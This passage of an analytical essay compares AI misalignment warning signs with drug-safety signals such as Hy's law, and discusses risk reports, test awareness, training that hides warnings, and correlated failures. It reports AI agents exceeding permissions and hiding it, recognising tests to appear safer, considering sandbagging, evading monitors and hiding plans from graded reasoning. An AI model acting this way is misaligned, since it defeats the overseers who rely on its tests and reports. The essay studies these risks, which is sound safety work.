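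Anthropic bases the claim about undiscovered tendencies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Much of this evidence is that Anthropic looked for warning signs of severe misalignment and did not find them. As with a drug trial that has no Hy's law cases, this is reassuring only if the danger would usually produce warning signs and the tests would detect them.

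Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might recognise tests more often, or be better at acting covertly, than it believes. Dangerous abilities and tendencies might also appear suddenly as models get larger.

METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) partly agreed with Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

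METR had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, again citing limited capabilities. This argument has to be made again for each new model, and it becomes weaker as models improve. It also makes little use of precursors, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe however often it cheats, and a much stronger one could be dangerous even if it cheats rarely.

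### Whether AI precursors meet the conditions

The first condition is that the milder event lies on the path to the severe one. Cheating on a programming test doesn't meet it, because the cheating ends when the test does. It is at most a sign of a wider tendency, as extra heartbeats may have been a sign of a damaged heart. Exceeding permissions is a better candidate, because an agent would probably have to gain unauthorised access before it could escape control. But a model could behave perfectly until it had an opportunity worth taking, and then cause severe harm without a useful warning, as fialuridine did.

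A model's account of what it would do is even weaker evidence. Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model to choose an action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a short question about whether a model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. A real agent would have to notice this opportunity among emails, chat messages and files, and then use its tools to copy itself. They argue that the answer is unlikely to predict what the agent would do, but concede that their evidence is preliminary.

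Minor misbehaviour is clearly more frequent than loss of control, but nobody knows by what factor. Researchers could measure the progression ratio for Hy's law because some patients in the registries died. AI researchers have no severe outcomes to count, so they can neither measure such a ratio nor check a proposed precursor against past cases. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

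Even if researchers measured the factor for one model, it might not apply to the next. The human liver stays the same from one drug trial to the next, whereas in AI the model itself changes, along with its training, its tools and the people and programs that monitor it. Huang and colleagues found that turning on a single setting, reasoning before answering, raised three Qwen models' scores for misaligned motives by 18 to 33%.

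Companies also replace models quickly. The newest Claude model in that study was Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 before the study appeared. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the software around a model and users change how they use it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a model that complies under one set of controls may not comply under another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

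The background rate is uncertain too, because models can overstep for innocent reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Someone has to judge whether such an event was a mistake or a deliberate violation, as a panel judges a potential Hy's law case. A placebo group would help, but it would require a model known to have no dangerous tendencies.

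### Models that recognise tests

In some ways, misbehaviour is easier to detect in AI agents than liver injury is in patients. A computer can record every step an agent takes, whereas a trial doctor may test a patient's blood only every two to four weeks. But a model might behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise with a patient's liver.

Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 1,000 runs when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. If the next version recognises 99% of tests but behaves the same in real use, the measured rate will fall to 1 in 100,000, and the new version will look ten times safer.

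The disagreement over Mythos 5 is a practical example of this problem. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its hacking exercise, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also identified the exercise as a test more often. XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the lower rate is weak evidence of how the models behave in real use.

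Models that recognise a test do not always exploit it. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, but 0.18 for deliberately hiding their abilities and 0.21 for interfering with controls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong awareness but was much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act against monitoring. However, a model that successfully hid its willingness to do so would also have scored low.

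Researchers at Anthropic try to reduce the problem by choosing case studies in which the model never mentions an evaluation. They acknowledge that this falls far short of ruling out subtler awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They also note that a simulation never perfectly copies real use.

### Training that removes the warning

When developers find minor misbehaviour, they usually try to train it away, which can suppress the warning without removing the danger. Kutasov and colleagues illustrate how this could happen, since the models they trained on cases like the test improved on the test but not on the audits.

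Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, addresses this risk in a section on "Goodharting", which means optimising a measure until it no longer reflects what people care about. Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

A model's written reasoning may reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it, but this warning sign is especially vulnerable to training. If graders reward reasoning that looks harmless, a model could learn to leave a harmful plan out of its reasoning and still carry it out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* draws attention to how much Anthropic's training exposed this reasoning to grading.

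Training against a marker can also do some good. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples that addressed its most troublesome motives, and its failure rate in the 400 cases fell from 32% to 25%. When they also told the monitoring model which kinds of evasion to expect, the rate fell to 22%. The improvement extended from short tests to longer tasks, but those tasks were simulated too, so real misbehaviour may have fallen less.

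### Copies that fail together

Formulas for drug injuries assume that patients are largely independent, so one patient's liver failure does not make another's more likely. But a company may run a million copies of an AI model with identical weights, and one unusual trigger, such as a change in the software they share, could make many of them misbehave at once.

If severe failures occur on average once per 100,000 runs, the expected number in a million runs is ten. The failures could occur separately, or there could be a 1% chance of a thousand at once and a 99% chance of none. Tests would probably miss the second kind of risk, which would also be harder to contain because people would have to respond to all the failures at the same time.

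For the same reason, a large number of runs can give a false impression of how much evidence there is. Testing one model 30,000 times may give a good estimate of how that model behaves in those tests. But for predicting how other models will behave, it is more like taking 30,000 blood samples from one patient than one sample from each of 30,000 patients.

### Three events in 30,000 runs

Suppose a developer runs an agent 30,000 times in realistic tests. In three runs, the agent knowingly exceeds its permissions and hides that it did so, and reviewers find no innocent explanation. The rate of this precursor is 1 in 10,000 runs. The severe event it might predict is sabotage that people cannot undo.

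If one in ten precursor events leads to such sabotage, as with Hy's law, severe events occur in 1 in 100,000 runs. If only one in 10,000 does, they occur in 1 in 100 million. The table shows how many severe events to expect in a million runs, with a 95% interval that allows for the small number of precursor events.

| Assumed ratio | Lower end | Best estimate | Upper end | Chance of at least one (best estimate) |
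|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 10 | 29 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1% |

In the migraine trial, the small number of cases caused most of the uncertainty. Here, the small number of events contributes a factor of 14 to the uncertainty, and the ratio contributes a factor of 1,000. Running ten times as many tests would therefore hardly reduce the uncertainty, because it would make only the count more precise.

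The ratio also changes the conclusion for the AI agent, though it did not for the migraine drug. A million runs of the agent would almost certainly include a severe event at the higher ratio and almost certainly not at the lower one. A larger deployment could still be dangerous at the lower ratio, since a billion runs would produce about ten severe events.

Both ratios are assumptions, and no record of outcomes favours either. The three events still prove that the agent sometimes deceives people about its access, and a rise to 30 events in the next version would be a good reason to delay its release.

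### Advantages of AI testers over doctors

AI testers could measure part of the missing ratio by saving a run at the moment the agent exceeds its permissions, then restarting it from that point many times in a sealed environment.

If the developer restarted each of the three runs 1,000 times and saw no sabotage, the rule of three would put the ratio for those starting points at about 1 in 1,000 at most. With 10,000 restarts each, the limit would be about 1 in 10,000. Either result would be strong evidence against a ratio of one in ten. However, the three starting points may not represent all the others, and the model may recognise the repeated situation as a test. Sabotage can also appear only if the simulation gives the agent a convincing opportunity.

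In replays of the hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. A belief that the target was fictional therefore does not fully explain the attacks.

Testers can also create models they know to be untrustworthy and check whether their methods detect them. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained could be used this way, like the control drug in a QT study. But a deliberately created problem may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so a method that detects these models could still miss others.

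Examining a model's internal calculations could help when its behaviour is misleading. Developers can read and alter the numbers a model calculates, as Angell and colleagues did to study rare harmful replies. If developers could reliably identify an intention to deceive, they would not have to wait for the model to act on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers do not yet understand these calculations well enough to evaluate safety rigorously.

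Companies can also search far more records for near misses than any hospital could. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three of the four cases in which Claude had entered real systems. That search missed a set of tests with internet access, which contained the fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records of many kinds. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse.

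Dividing four incidents by 481 million records does not give a meaningful rate, because in many of those runs the model probably had no chance to enter a real system. The calculation should include only runs in which it could have done so, just as a drug trial's rate of liver injury should exclude patients who took the drug for only a week. The first search also missed an incident, so developers need to measure what fraction of incidents their log searches find.

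Logs can reveal near misses that test scores don't record. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent that fails because of a small coding error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test, then answered honestly. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded only the honest answer. They advise designing searches for rare, serious events to miss as few as possible, since people can check the small number of results by hand.

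METR recommended in its 2025 review that Anthropic track incidents. Public records have been less useful so far. The OECD runs a monitor that labels AI events in the news as incidents or hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), covers Anthropic's disclosures about a model it had decided not to release. News reports like this can alert people to a danger, but they do not give the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong.

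Researchers could estimate a ratio only if developers published that number alongside their near misses, using the same definitions for each new model. Researchers would also need to know what happened after each near miss, including whether someone intervened, to distinguish harmless events from dangerous ones that people stopped in time.
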